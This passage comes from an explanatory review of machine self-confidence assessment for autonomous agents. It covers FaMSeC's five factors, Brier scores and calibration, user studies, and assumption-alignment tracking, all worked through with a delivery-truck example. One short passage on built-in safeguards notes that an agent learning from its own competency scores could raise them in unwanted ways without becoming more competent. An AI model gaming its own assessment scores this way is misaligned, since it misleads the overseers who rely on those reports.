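Engineers could treat any solver quality above 1 as 1 and stretch the range from 0 to 1 over the whole scale. This would correct the top of the scale, but the midpoint would represent a solver quality of 0.5, which doesn't correspond to breaking even.

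In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues wrote that the factors need not share a scale as long as each has a clear "confidence direction", meaning that a reader knows which end is good. This is enough to list the five scores separately. A gated report also needs a minimum acceptable score for each factor, such as 0 for expected outcome and 0.8 for solver quality. Taking the average or the lowest score requires comparable scales, because both depend on the relative sizes of the scores.

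### Why multiplying the scores is wrong

Multiplying the scores on their existing scales gives absurd results, even though a product may seem a natural way to represent a chain in which every link has to hold. The unfinished policy scored 0.04 for solver quality and −1 for expected outcome. The product is −0.04, which looks close to breaking even. If solver quality is first rescaled to −0.96, both scores are negative and their product is +0.96, which looks almost perfect.

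Rescaling every score to a range from 0 to 1 removes the problem with signs, but the results are still not probabilities. A solver quality of 0.8 does not mean that the plan has an 80% chance of being right. A truck that did well on every factor, scoring 0.8 on all five, would get a product of 0.33.

Multiplying probabilities in this way also requires independent events, but the factors overlap. The expected outcome score already includes the effect of poor planning, because it comes from the agent's own policy. Suppose a weak planner gets the truck through on 60% of simulated runs. Multiplying by a solver rating of 0.5 would cut this to 30% and count the planner's mistakes twice.

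A proper calculation would use conditional probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is right, and the truck succeeds 80% of the time if it is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong. The overall chance of success is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives 0.72, but this assumes that the truck always fails when the model is wrong. Solver quality needs no separate term, because the success rates with a right model and with a wrong one already reflect the truck's actual policy. But FaMSeC doesn't supply these inputs. A goodness-of-fit test doesn't give the probability that the model is right, and the agent can't simulate its success rate in a world it has modelled incorrectly.

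Israelsen and colleagues describe a related approach that predates FaMSeC, in which Kuter and Miller, and later Sweet and colleagues, treated self-confidence as a combination of the probability of success and its sensitivity to uncertain data. The truck might report a 77% chance of success that drops to 50% if its model is wrong. This report is more informative than one merged score, but it can cover only the uncertainties that someone has listed and quantified.

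### How much should the dispatcher have to read?

Five separate scores show where a problem is, which a single number does not. But they take longer to read, and the dispatcher has to know how the factors depend on one another. In the Boulder group's online study of supervisors, each participant judged 40 deliveries, so showing all five scores would have meant 200 numbers per participant.

Israelsen and Ahmed suggest using the total as a "simple shorthand signal" that users can break down when they need to. For the truck, the first line of the report could be a recommendation to send or hold it, followed by the weak factor furthest upstream. The dispatcher could open the full list if she disagreed. She wouldn't have to read the list every time, but in a hurry she might accept a wrong recommendation to send the truck without opening it.

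The report's readers may also have no technical training. *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020) starts from the position that people who supervise robots need a sound basis for relying on them, even if they are not robotics experts. A score of −0.16 does not help such a reader much, so for the online study the Boulder researchers converted the numerical scores to Likert values, a short ordered set of ratings like those in opinion surveys.

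The choice of cut-offs affects what the ratings mean. Suppose the designers divide the expected outcome scale into five equal bands, from "very bad" to "very good". For the truck that gains 400 or loses 1,300, the bands correspond to these success rates:

| Rating | Expected outcome score | Chance of a safe delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Below −0.6 | Below about 45% |
| Bad | −0.6 to −0.2 | 45% to 68% |
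| Fair | −0.2 to 0.2 | 68% to 83% |
| Good | 0.2 to 0.6 | 83% to 93% |
| Very good | Above 0.6 | Above 93% |

A truck that fails on 30% of its trips and one that fails on 18% would both get a "fair" rating, though many dispatchers would treat them differently. The success rates also apply only to these rewards, since a larger penalty for capture would mean the truck needed a higher success rate to earn the same rating.

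Equal bands for solver quality would bring back the mismatch between the scales. The middle band would run from 0.8 to 1.2, so a planner as good as the trusted solver would be rated only "fair". If the trusted solver were optimal, no planner could be rated higher. Designers would need separate cut-offs for each factor, or phrases that state the comparison, such as "as good as the reference planner" and "likely to fall short of the minimum reward".

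## How can anyone check that the scores are right?

A high score doesn't prove that the truck is competent. The agent may forecast badly, or it may forecast well for a model that doesn't match the real roads. Even accurate scores may not help the dispatcher if she misreads or ignores them. Each problem needs its own test, so researchers can compare forecasts with results, check how the scores change when the model is wrong, and see whether the scores help people make decisions.

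### Comparing forecasts with results

The Brier score measures how close a set of probability forecasts comes to what actually happens. Israelsen and colleagues suggest it for checking the expected outcome factor. For $N$ runs, it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(f_n - o_n)^2$$

where $f_n$ is the forecast probability that run $n$ succeeds, and $o_n$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

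Suppose two trucks each make ten deliveries and succeed on six:

- The first truck forecasts 0.9 every time. Each success adds 0.01 to the sum and each failure adds 0.81, so its Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33.
- The second truck forecasts 0.6 every time. Each success adds 0.16 and each failure adds 0.36, so its Brier score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

The overconfident truck does worse than a forecaster that always gives 0.5. For an agent that always makes the same forecast $f$ and succeeds on a proportion $p$ of its runs, the score splits into two parts:

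$$B = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first part is the penalty for a wrong forecast, which is 0.09 for the first truck and 0 for the second. The second part comes from chance and is 0.24 for both. An agent gets its best expected score by forecasting its true success rate, so it gains nothing from exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates, is a weaker requirement. The truck that always forecasts 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help the dispatcher choose between trips. Suppose a third truck forecasts 0.8 for five trips and succeeds on four, and forecasts 0.4 for another five and succeeds on two. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it has a lower Brier score, 0.20, because its forecasts separate the safer trips from the riskier ones.

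A good Brier score doesn't mean that the agent does the task well. If the gang always catches the truck, and the truck always forecasts a 0 chance of success, its score is perfect. The part of the score due to chance also depends on how hard the task is, so Brier scores are useful mainly for comparing forecasters on the same set of tasks.

The Brier score needs a probability, but most FaMSeC scores aren't probabilities. The zero-order version of the expected outcome score is easy to convert to a probability, but the first-order version isn't.

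The robots that Conlon and colleagues tested report their outcome assessments on a scale from 0 to 1, but these scores are not probabilities. The truck that met the dispatcher's standard on 70% of its simulated runs would get 0.69 with four outcome classes and 0.60 with five. (These figures use the logarithm of the partial-moment ratio. The 2024 paper prints the formula without the logarithm, but that version could never give a score below 0.5, and the paper defines "very bad confidence" as a score below 0.25.) The published Brier tests therefore check the probability of success that the agent estimates from its simulated runs, not the final score.

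### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Most published accuracy tests involve agents that learn their model from data. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate varied samples resembling its training data. Their version also keeps a memory of earlier steps in a run. They trained it on runs with random actions so that it would not depend on any one task. To forecast the outcome of a run, the agent gives the network only the starting state, simulates the rest of the run many times under its own policy, and counts the successes.

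The researchers made 1,000 forecasts on each of two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. In Pusher, a two-jointed arm pushes a ball to a target. Some versions added random noise to the actions, and one version of Pusher varied the arm's strength between 50% and 100% but left the strength out of the model's data.

They compared the autoencoder with two other networks. One has no memory and predicts each step as a normal curve. The other has a memory but always makes the same single prediction. The table shows the Brier scores:

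| Task | Autoencoder with memory | Normal curve, no memory | Single prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noisy | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden changes in strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The autoencoder had the best score in every condition, though by only a small margin on CartPole without noise. The single-prediction network can forecast only success or failure, so its Brier score is the proportion of its forecasts that were wrong. On noisy CartPole, that was almost half.

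Acharya and colleagues also drew a calibration curve for Pusher, which plots the observed success rate against the forecast success rate. The autoencoder came closest to the ideal diagonal line, while the network without memory tended to give forecasts near 0 or 1.

The comparison lacks the simplest baseline, a forecaster that always gives the average success rate. If the arm succeeded on 90% of the trials, that forecaster would score 0.09, about the same as the autoencoder's average of 0.088 on Pusher. The results show that the autoencoder forecasts better than the other two networks, but not how well its forecasts separate the trials that will succeed from those that will fail.

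#### Separating chance from ignorance

An agent can be unsure of an outcome because the world is random or because it has too little data. A network trained on scarce data can confuse the two and treat its own ignorance as randomness in the world. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, separate them as follows:

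1. They train several networks on the same data. The amount by which the networks disagree indicates how much the data leave undecided.
2. They pick one of the networks at random and subtract its forecast from what actually happened.
3. They train an autoencoder on these differences.
4. To make a forecast, they add a difference generated by the autoencoder to one network's prediction.

Tests of this method used Pusher and a simulated drone that had to reach a target within a set time while carrying a payload whose weight was not in the model. Each test used 250 scenarios, once with ample training data and once with less (a tenth as much for Pusher). The baselines were the autoencoder design from the 2022 paper and a network without memory.

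| Task and training data | New method | 2022 autoencoder | Normal curve, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, ample | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Pusher, scarce | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Drone, ample | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, scarce | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The new method had the best score in every test. But both baselines always scored worse than 0.25, which an agent would get by forecasting 50% every time, and the new method barely beat that score for the drone with scarce data. The new method scored slightly better on Pusher with less data than with more, probably by chance.

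The 2022 autoencoder scored between 0.06 and 0.12 on Pusher in the first paper and 0.39 or more in the second. The papers set up the task differently, but a change this large means that a good result on one version of a task is weak evidence of how the method will do on another.

#### Other evidence on accuracy

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* tests the scores indirectly, by having simulated robots choose the delivery goal in which they have the most confidence. If the scores carried no information, this would work no better than choosing a goal at random. On the fixed map, the robots that used the scores made significantly more deliveries than those that chose at random, so the scores were good enough to rank the goals. This doesn't show that a confidence of 0.8 means an 80% success rate.

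The threshold experiments with the wheeled robot tested whether its reports were up to date, not whether they matched its success rate.

Israelsen and colleagues generated 500 road networks for the truck and dropped 159 that were too dense for people to read, or that put the truck right next to the goal or the gang. For each of the remaining 341, they plotted the two scores against the result of one simulated delivery. Successes were more common where both scores were high. The researchers made the plot after settling the formulas, so they could not have adjusted the formulas to fit it.

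The plot supports the expected outcome scores more strongly than the solver quality scores. The trusted solver planned all the deliveries, so the solver quality scores should all have been close to 1. Scores far from 1 probably come from errors in the surrogate's predictions, for example on networks that were easier than their size suggested.

#### Four criteria for a self-assessment

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the Acharya and Conlon tests. Its Competency-Aware Machine Learning program asked researchers to specify metrics for four aspects of self-assessment:

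| Criterion | Question | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment include everything that affects competency? | An assessment that ignores flooded roads falls short. |
| Correctness | Does the agent know the effect of each influence? | The truck should know how much heavy rain weakens its sensors. |
| Fidelity | Does the agent predict its level of competency accurately? | If it forecasts 80%, it should deliver about 80% of its loads. |
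| Reliability | Does the agent stay at the level it stated? | A truck that delivers 90% of its loads in summer and 70% in winter does not stay at 80%. |

The words "coverage" and "correctness" have a different meaning here than in the interpretation factor.

The Brier score assesses fidelity, but it can't show whether the agent has missed an influence unless that influence varies during the test. A truck tested only in dry weather could have an excellent Brier score even if it doesn't account for floods.

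Ahmed, who helped create the framework, co-wrote all of the papers behind these accuracy tests. Other groups have focused on their own methods. For example, *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, describes robots that evaluate themselves by tracking whether their design assumptions hold. Running both methods on the same robots would be a stronger test than either group's own experiments.

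### When the agent's model is wrong

Most of the evidence for an agent's scores comes from its own model. Suppose the gang is too slow in the truck's model, so 90% of simulated deliveries succeed. If engineers check this forecast with another 1,000 runs in the same model, about 90% will succeed again and the Brier score will be about 0.09. If the truck succeeds on only half of its real trips, the forecast's Brier score on those trips is 0.41. The results used to check a forecast must come from outside the agent's model. In the Acharya tests, the forecasts came from a learned network and the results from a separate simulated environment.

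Israelsen and colleagues compare this danger to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overestimate their ability. The psychologist David Dunning argues that people need some of the missing skill to notice that they lack it. Similarly, the truck would need a better model of the gang to detect that its forecast is wrong.

Real runs can expose a large error quickly. A truck whose true success rate matches its forecast of 0.9 has only about a 1% chance of succeeding on six or fewer of ten trips. Smaller errors take longer to find. A truck whose true rate is 0.8 will typically succeed on eight of ten trips, but if the forecast of 0.9 were correct, a result that poor would still occur about 26% of the time. With 80 successes in 100 trips, that chance falls to about 0.2%. The company loses a load on each failed trip, so it may not want to collect that much evidence.

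#### Forecasts in unfamiliar conditions

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) report a preliminary experiment showing that a forecast of success can stay high when the model is least reliable. They trained several networks on the Pusher task and used the networks' disagreement to measure the uncertainty caused by gaps in the agent's model. The agent had to forecast whether the ball would reach the target within 30 seconds.

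| Condition | Uncertainty from chance (bits) | Uncertainty from lack of knowledge (bits) | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Noisy, with training on the noise | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| States outside the training range | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

The model's lack of knowledge was greatest in the unfamiliar states, as it should be, but the agent was more confident there than in the noisy conditions its networks had trained on. The paper gives no observed success rates, so we can't tell whether the forecast of 84.3% is too high. Either way, a supervisor who saw only the forecasts would have no warning that one of them rested on states the networks had never seen.

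Reporting the uncertainty next to the forecast would help, but this measure can miss errors that the networks share because they all learn from the same data. If all of the truck's data came from before fuel prices rose, its networks could agree closely, and wrongly, that the gang never waits in ambush.

#### The two built-in safeguards

Israelsen and colleagues write that the dependence between FaMSeC's factors helps limit unwarranted confidence, because a low model validity score is a reason to doubt a high expected outcome score. This works only if the model validity score is low when the model is wrong, and that score has no finished formula yet.

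The other safeguard is that the competency standard comes from outside the agent, so a truck can't improve its score by deciding that two captures in ten are acceptable. But the agent's own model still predicts the results that are compared with the standard, and even a strict standard doesn't correct a forecast that is too optimistic.

The researchers acknowledge that designers could also build an agent to satisfy the standard without making it more competent. This could happen by accident if the standard uses the same rewards that the agent tries to maximise. For example, the cautious truck that always arrives after twelve steps earns −200 and scores −1 against a standard of 0. If engineers raise the reward for a delivery from 1,000 to 2,000 to discourage the truck from hiding, and it still takes twelve steps, it earns 800 and scores +1.

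An evaluator can reduce this risk by basing the standard on measures that the engineers don't adjust, such as minutes of delay or the proportion of loads delivered. The DARPA program avoided another version of it by considering only agents that did not use their competency reports to improve their performance. An agent that learned from its own scores could learn to raise them in ways that nobody wanted.

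### Do the scores help people decide?

Even an accurate score is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Israelsen tested whether it does in an online study of 255 paid participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant acted as dispatcher for 40 simulated deliveries. For each delivery, they saw a map showing the truck, the gang and the goal, and chose whether to send the truck or cancel the run.

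The study showed each participant a rating for expected outcome, a rating for solver quality, or both, while a control group saw only the map. The payment rules rewarded participants for each approved run that succeeded, and penalised them heavily for each one that ended in capture and lightly for each cancelled run.

An example with invented point values shows why accurate reports should help. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a capture loses 3 and a cancellation loses 0.5. Approving a run is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 62.5%. If half of the 40 runs have a 90% chance of success and half have a 30% chance, a participant who can't tell them apart should cancel them all and finish with −20 points. A participant who can tell them apart should approve only the safer runs and would average +2 points. The truck drives equally well in both cases, so the whole gain comes from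 choosing which runs to approve.

The reports did improve the participants' results. Israelsen and Ahmed summarise the effects of seeing either or both ratings:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Total delivery score | Strong improvement |
| Trust in the truck, from surveys afterwards | Weaker increase |
| Time taken to decide | Negligible change |

Israelsen and colleagues report that the group with both ratings performed significantly better than the other groups, which suggests that two ratings are better than one. The earlier summary doesn't separate one rating from two. Both papers describe the effects in words, and the full analysis is in Israelsen's 2019 doctoral thesis.

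The researchers regard the small increase in trust as a good sign. The deliveries were difficult, so a large increase would have suggested that participants trusted the truck merely because it came with a report. This is reasonable, but average trust can't show whether people trusted the truck at the right times. The delivery score is better evidence, because participants could raise it only by telling good runs from bad ones.

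The study has some limits as evidence about real dispatchers. Its participants were online workers who made one simple choice per map. It also used the researchers' own generated networks, where the simulated results came from the same model as the scores. Participants therefore saw reports from a truck whose model was right, and the study doesn't show how they would have responded to a confident report from a truck whose model was wrong. People who have learned that the ratings are useful might be more likely to follow a bad one.

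Later studies used robots in navigation and search tasks. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) found that teams had significantly fewer failures when the robot gave an informed report than when it gave none, and that people adjusted how much control they took based on the report. People also aborted more runs when they had a report, so some of the drop in failures may have come from runs that never finished. According to Israelsen and colleagues, another 2022 study compared reports from the framework with randomly generated ones and found results similar to those of the delivery study.

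## Are the five factors complete, or could the list have been drawn differently?

Israelsen and colleagues write that the five factors are "not necessarily exhaustive", that others could reasonably be added, and that FaMSeC is not the only way to assess competency. If a factor is missing, a dispatcher could see five good scores for a truck that is about to fail. The researchers also say that not every factor matters for every task. For example, if a Markov decision process describes the task perfectly and its rewards match the user's wishes, there is nothing left for interpretation and model validity to measure. Israelsen and Ahmed add that the five are mainly for assessing competence before a run, and that an agent might need further factors to assess itself during or after one.

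### The case for these five

The best argument for the list is that it follows the steps this kind of agent takes to turn a command into action. Interpretation, model validity and solver quality each rate a repairable part of the software, so a low score suggests what to fix.

Expected outcome and past performance are harder to justify this way. Expected outcome is a forecast, which can be low even when every part of the software works perfectly. Past performance is evidence about the whole agent. The list therefore mixes parts of the agent with a prediction and a record, and a low score on either of the last two does not by itself show what to repair.

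The diagram also suggests a test of completeness. The truck's forecast is right if all of these conditions hold:

- The formal task is the one the dispatcher meant.
- The model's probabilities match the real roads and the real gang.
- The truck knows its own position and the gang's.
- The software follows the same policy on the road as it did in simulation.

Interpretation covers the first condition and model validity the second, but no factor directly covers the other two. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They assess only decision-making and take abilities such as perception for granted, which they describe as a first step that suits the common engineering practice of designing sensing, reasoning and acting as separate stages.

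### Five failures the truck might meet

Concrete faults show how much the gap matters. The table gives the factors that ought to respond to each one, going by their definitions.

| Failure | Factors that should respond | Could the score fall before departure? |
|---|---|---|
| The position sensor reports the wrong junction | Model validity | Only if earlier logs show the fault |
| The steering motor is worn | Model validity, past performance | Only if it was worn on earlier trips |
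| The onboard processor overheats | Solver quality, expected outcome | Only if the truck tests its planner on the hot processor |
| A second gang arrives | Interpretation (coverage), model validity, past performance | Only if somebody has reported the gang |
| The dispatcher changes the destination during the trip | Interpretation | No |

If a position sensor's readings jump between distant junctions, the execution log will show improbable moves, so model validity should fall. But the engineers might then change the transition probabilities, which were right, instead of fixing the sensor. A sensor that always reports the junction one block east of the truck is harder to detect, because the log may look normal until the truck tries to turn into a road that isn't there.

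A partially observable model would include the probability of each sensor reading, and model validity could in principle test those probabilities too. Israelsen and colleagues nevertheless say that the present factors would not account for the limits of such an agent's perception. The agent's decisions depend on its whole history of actions and readings, so it is difficult to distinguish a poor decision from a poor reading.

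Suppose wear in the steering motor cuts the truck's chance of reaching the intended junction from 70% to 50%. An engineer flags the model whenever it gives less than a 5% chance of seeing that few or fewer successful moves. On a six-move trip, the flag triggers only if the truck succeeds on at most one move, which happens 11% of the time with the worn motor. With 40 logged moves, the flag catches the fault 79% of the time. Model validity can therefore detect slow wear from accumulated logs, but it will usually miss a motor that fails during a short delivery.

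If heat slows the truck's processor, the effect on solver quality depends on how the engineers programmed the search. If the planner stops after a fixed time, it completes fewer simulations and chooses worse moves, and solver quality will fall if the truck recalculates it under those conditions. If the planner always completes 1,000 simulations, its choices stay the same but arrive late, and solver quality doesn't change because it doesn't measure speed.

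Defenders of the list could correctly reply that every score is defined to depend on the context, which includes the processor's temperature. But the truck's model has no variable for temperature, so its simulations will be the same on a cool morning and a hot afternoon.

The truck's states include the position of only one gang. If a second gang robs it at a junction that seemed safe, the model gives that event a probability of zero, so model validity drops sharply, but only after the robbery. A measure of coverage could have identified the missing gang beforehand, but nobody has one. Israelsen and colleagues also limit their framework to a single agent, though they think some of its ideas may transfer to several. Two trucks from the same bakery could each score well on all five factors and still block each other in a narrow street.

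If the dispatcher changes her mind about the destination without telling the truck, none of its scores will change. Reassessment during the run, as in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, wouldn't help, because a smooth drive to the wrong address would still match the predictions of the truck's model. Once she sends a new command, the truck can translate it, plan again and recalculate its scores.

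Model validity responds to three of the five failures because almost any fault eventually makes events differ from predictions. Engineers who interpret this factor broadly can therefore defend the list as nearly complete. But a low score could then mean a bad sensor, a worn motor, an unknown gang or a wrong probability, each of which needs a different repair. This weakens the argument that the list helps people identify what to fix.

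A sixth factor for perception would be the clearest improvement. The early scheme by Hutchins and colleagues rated an unmanned vehicle's sensors as well as its planners, and in 2022 Israelsen and Ahmed listed adapting FaMSeC to perception among their ongoing work.

### Would a single probability be enough?

The opposite objection is that five factors are too many. The dispatcher wants to know whether the truck will succeed, and a single forecast could account for everything the agent is unsure of. Let $c$ stand for each possible meaning of the command, $m$ for each possible model of the world, and $\pi$ for the policy the truck will follow. If the uncertainties about command and model are independent, the forecast is

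$$P(\text{success})=\sum_c\sum_m P(c)\,P(m)\,P(\text{success}\mid c,m,\pi)$$

If the planner's choices are partly random, the agent can average over the policies it might produce in the same way.

This example, with invented numbers, assumes the command is certain and compares deliveries in two towns. In the familiar town, the engineers know how the gang behaves, and the truck succeeds on 70% of trips. In the new town, they have two equally plausible models of the gang. The truck succeeds on 90% of trips if the gang rides slowly and 50% if it rides fast, which again averages 70%.

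Suppose the dispatcher gains 1 point for a success, loses 3 for a capture and 0.5 for a cancellation, as in the earlier example. Before she decides, she could also pay a scout to find out how fast the gang rides.

| | Familiar town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the next trip | 70% | 70% |
| Expected Brier score of that forecast | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Average points without a scout | −0.20 | −0.20 |
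| Average points with a scout (before paying) | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chance that ten trips all succeed | 3% | 17% |

The forecasts for the next trip are equally good, so splitting them into factors wouldn't make them more accurate. But the scout is worth 0.25 points per trip in the new town, because the dispatcher can send the truck when the gang is slow and cancel when it is fast. In the familiar town the scout has nothing to discover. The dispatcher could decide where to send the scout from a separate report on the model, but not from the 70% figure.

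The last row matters to a company planning a series of deliveries. In the new town the same gang affects every trip, so the trips tend to succeed or fail together.

A single distribution can include all this information if the agent reports the results for each model separately, and it can also show how narrow the truck's successes are. The example therefore supports separating the sources of uncertainty but doesn't show that there should be five factors.

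Solver quality shows whether a better planner could improve the result, but it adds nothing to the forecast, which already reflects the agent's own planner.

A test of model validity, however, can show that all of an agent's models are wrong, which averaging over them can't. Suppose the gang in the new town lies in ambush, and the truck succeeds on only 4 of its first 20 trips. The agent will become almost certain that the gang is fast, because that model fits the results better than its other one, and will keep forecasting about 50%. A goodness-of-fit test would show that a result this bad has a probability of only about 0.6% even with a fast gang. The engineers would then know that both models are wrong, though not why.

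According to Israelsen and colleagues, Guyer and Dietterich also produce a single forecast of this kind. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets its margins of error from earlier cases, to estimate the probability that an agent's total reward will fall in a range the user chose. Israelsen and colleagues note that this method doesn't rate the solver against a standard. This limits its use for diagnosis, but its forecasts may be just as accurate as those of Israelsen and colleagues.

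### Checking assumptions one by one

Researchers at Brigham Young University and Texas A&M University have developed the most detailed alternative to FaMSeC. Their method, assumption-alignment tracking, starts from the assumptions behind each of a robot's decision-making algorithms. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, introduced it with a simulated robot that had to reach its charger, and Cao and colleagues turned it into a general procedure:

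1. Designers list the assumptions and write a small program, called an alignment checker, to test each one. For the truck, one checker might test whether sensor readings arrive on time, and another whether the truck goes straight when it should.
2. They add a few progress checkers, which measure how the task is going, such as the average speed so far.
3. During the run, the robot smooths the alignment results over time so that one noisy reading doesn't count too much.
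4. The planner estimates the remaining time as if every assumption held.
5. The robot searches its past runs for the moments when its checkers gave the most similar results.
6. It uses what happened after those moments to correct the planner's estimate, and calculates the probability of meeting the deadline.

For each similar past moment $n$, the forecast of the total time is

$$\hat T_n=t+\bar C_t\,\eta_n$$

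where $t$ is the time elapsed, $\bar C_t$ is the planner's estimate of the time remaining, and $\eta_n$ is the ratio of actual to planned remaining time in the past run.

Suppose the truck is 10 minutes into its trip, the planner predicts 20 more, and the deadline is 45 minutes. In three similar past moments, the rest of the trip took 1, 1.5 and 2.5 times as long as planned, which gives total trip forecasts of 30, 40 and 60 minutes. If the robot weights these cases by similarity at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its estimated probability of success is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, because only the first two meet the deadline.

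The method produces a single probability, but its list of failed checks can also help an engineer find the fault. It has separate checkers for sensors and motors, so it directly covers two of the failures that FaMSeC can register only through model validity or past performance.

#### How well it worked

Gautam and colleagues varied the camera's noise and distortion and the robot's speed and steering in four mazes, with 41 simulations in each. The number of violated assumptions correlated strongly with the time taken to reach the charger (0.78 to 0.89). But the researchers chose faults that their checkers could detect, so the result doesn't show how well the method works for unexpected faults.

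Cao and colleagues then tested forecasts in three settings. The first used the four mazes, two for training and two for testing. The second was a simulated grid world, where they trained on cases with at most one wrong assumption about the world and tested on cases with two. In the third, a real robot arm had 300 seconds to arrange coloured blocks on a table, with 30 training runs and 30 test runs.

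The area under the ROC curve measured how well the forecasts separated successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In all three settings, the forecasts separated the two well by halfway through the allotted time. This happened much earlier in the mazes and the block task, where a camera covered the whole scene, than in the grid world, where the robot sensed only its immediate surroundings.

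Alignment checkers gave better early forecasts than progress checkers because they could detect a bad camera image before the robot had lost any time. They also responded faster when the researchers added or removed camera noise mid-run.

Several tests exposed weaknesses:

- **Damage outside the training data.** The researchers made the robot's wheels pull to one side at least twice as strongly as in any training run. The checkers detected the problem, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time because its past runs didn't show how bad the consequences would be.
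- **A missing checker.** Walls appeared in the grid world after the robot's fifteenth move. No alignment checker covered collisions, so the alignment-only forecast ignored the robot's repeated crashes for several moves, while a progress checker that counted them responded much sooner.
- **A faulty checker.** For the first minute of one run, a person moved each block just before the robot arm could grasp it. The checker that should have detected movement on the table failed, and the alignment-only forecast stayed optimistic. The progress checkers led the robot to predict failure within about 30 to 40 seconds.

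The missing and faulty checkers support the Boulder researchers' argument that designers can't list every assumption that matters. The self-assessment also took more effort to build than the robot's decision-making software, with over 2,700 lines of code compared with about 1,100 in the maze study.

Cao and colleagues found that they could save some of this effort. They repeated the maze forecasts, each time using only the checkers for sensors, motors, the environment, or the algorithms' outputs. Every subset beat chance from the start and, after 10% of the allotted time, separated successes from failures well. The sensor checkers offered the best balance of accuracy and effort, while those for motors and outputs were less accurate at first. The faults in this study came from the camera and the wheels, so different checkers might work better for other faults.

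#### Does it replace the five factors?

Cao and colleagues criticise FaMSeC for lacking a systematic way to identify all the factors, assess them accurately and combine them. This is fair, but their own method also relies on designers to think of the right assumptions. They also write that FaMSeC uses only progress checkers. Like a progress checker, an expected outcome score summarises many assumptions at once, but it is available before the truck has made any progress.

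The two approaches also overlap. In the grid world, Cao and colleagues wrote checkers for the robot's states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and goal, which FaMSeC covers under model validity or interpretation. Another checker tested whether the robot's estimated chance of success was above 50%, a simple form of FaMSeC's expected outcome factor. The search through earlier runs uses the same kind of evidence as the past performance factor.

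Failed checks don't always identify the cause either. In the mazes, camera noise often made the robot's software report a problem with its wheels. An engineer who saw both warnings would still have to work out which one was right, just as with two low FaMSeC scores.

The wheel damage shows that a probability also needs some indication of when to trust it. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment that estimates whether the first prediction is correct. One of its four inputs is the average distance between the current situation and the most similar ones in the training data. A large distance is a reason to doubt the prediction, much as low model validity is a reason to doubt the expected outcome score. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich started from a different list, but they also found a reason to report more than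 one number.

The methods could work together. Cao and colleagues suggest using self-confidence scores as progress checkers. The truck could use FaMSeC to assess its competence before the first trip, when there are no past runs to search, and a few sensor and motor checkers could cover the faults FaMSeC leaves out.

### Other ways to divide the problem

Cao and colleagues also propose a broader division. They argue that before a robot can assess itself, it needs to know whether it has the algorithms for the task, what counts as acceptable performance, and how well it is likely to do. Their method addresses only the last. FaMSeC has a competency standard for acceptable performance but no factor for missing abilities. If the only route to the stadium includes a ferry and the truck has no action for boarding one, the closest match among the five factors is the coverage part of interpretation.

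Norton and colleagues (2022) collected metrics for robot self-assessment. Cao and colleagues summarise several of them:

| Metric | What it measures | Closest FaMSeC factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mission progress | How much of the task the robot has finished | Expected outcome, if the robot recalculates it during the run |
| Predicted versus actual completion time | How accurate the robot's time estimate was | Model validity |
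| Reliability | How long the robot keeps meeting its performance standard | Past performance |
| Alignment of uncertainty and performance | Whether the robot is less certain when it performs worse | None, since it tests the scores themselves |

An observer can measure these metrics whatever software the robot runs, but assessing the five factors requires access to the agent's model and planner. The metrics are therefore easier to compare across manufacturers but less useful for finding a fault. A long delay shows that something went wrong on the truck's trip, but not whether the model or the planner caused it.

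Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir's 2024 survey of self-assessment algorithms groups them by method. Israelsen and colleagues describe its three classes:

- **Test-based methods** compare observations with predictions or limits. Assumption-alignment tracking belongs here, as does a method by Ramesh and colleagues that looks for changes in a mobile robot's physical signals.
- **Learning-based methods** train a model of the agent's competence, as the competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues do.
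- **Knowledge-based methods** reason from facts that experts have entered. Frasca and colleagues' robots, for example, use the conditions that must hold before and after each action to estimate their chances of completing a task.

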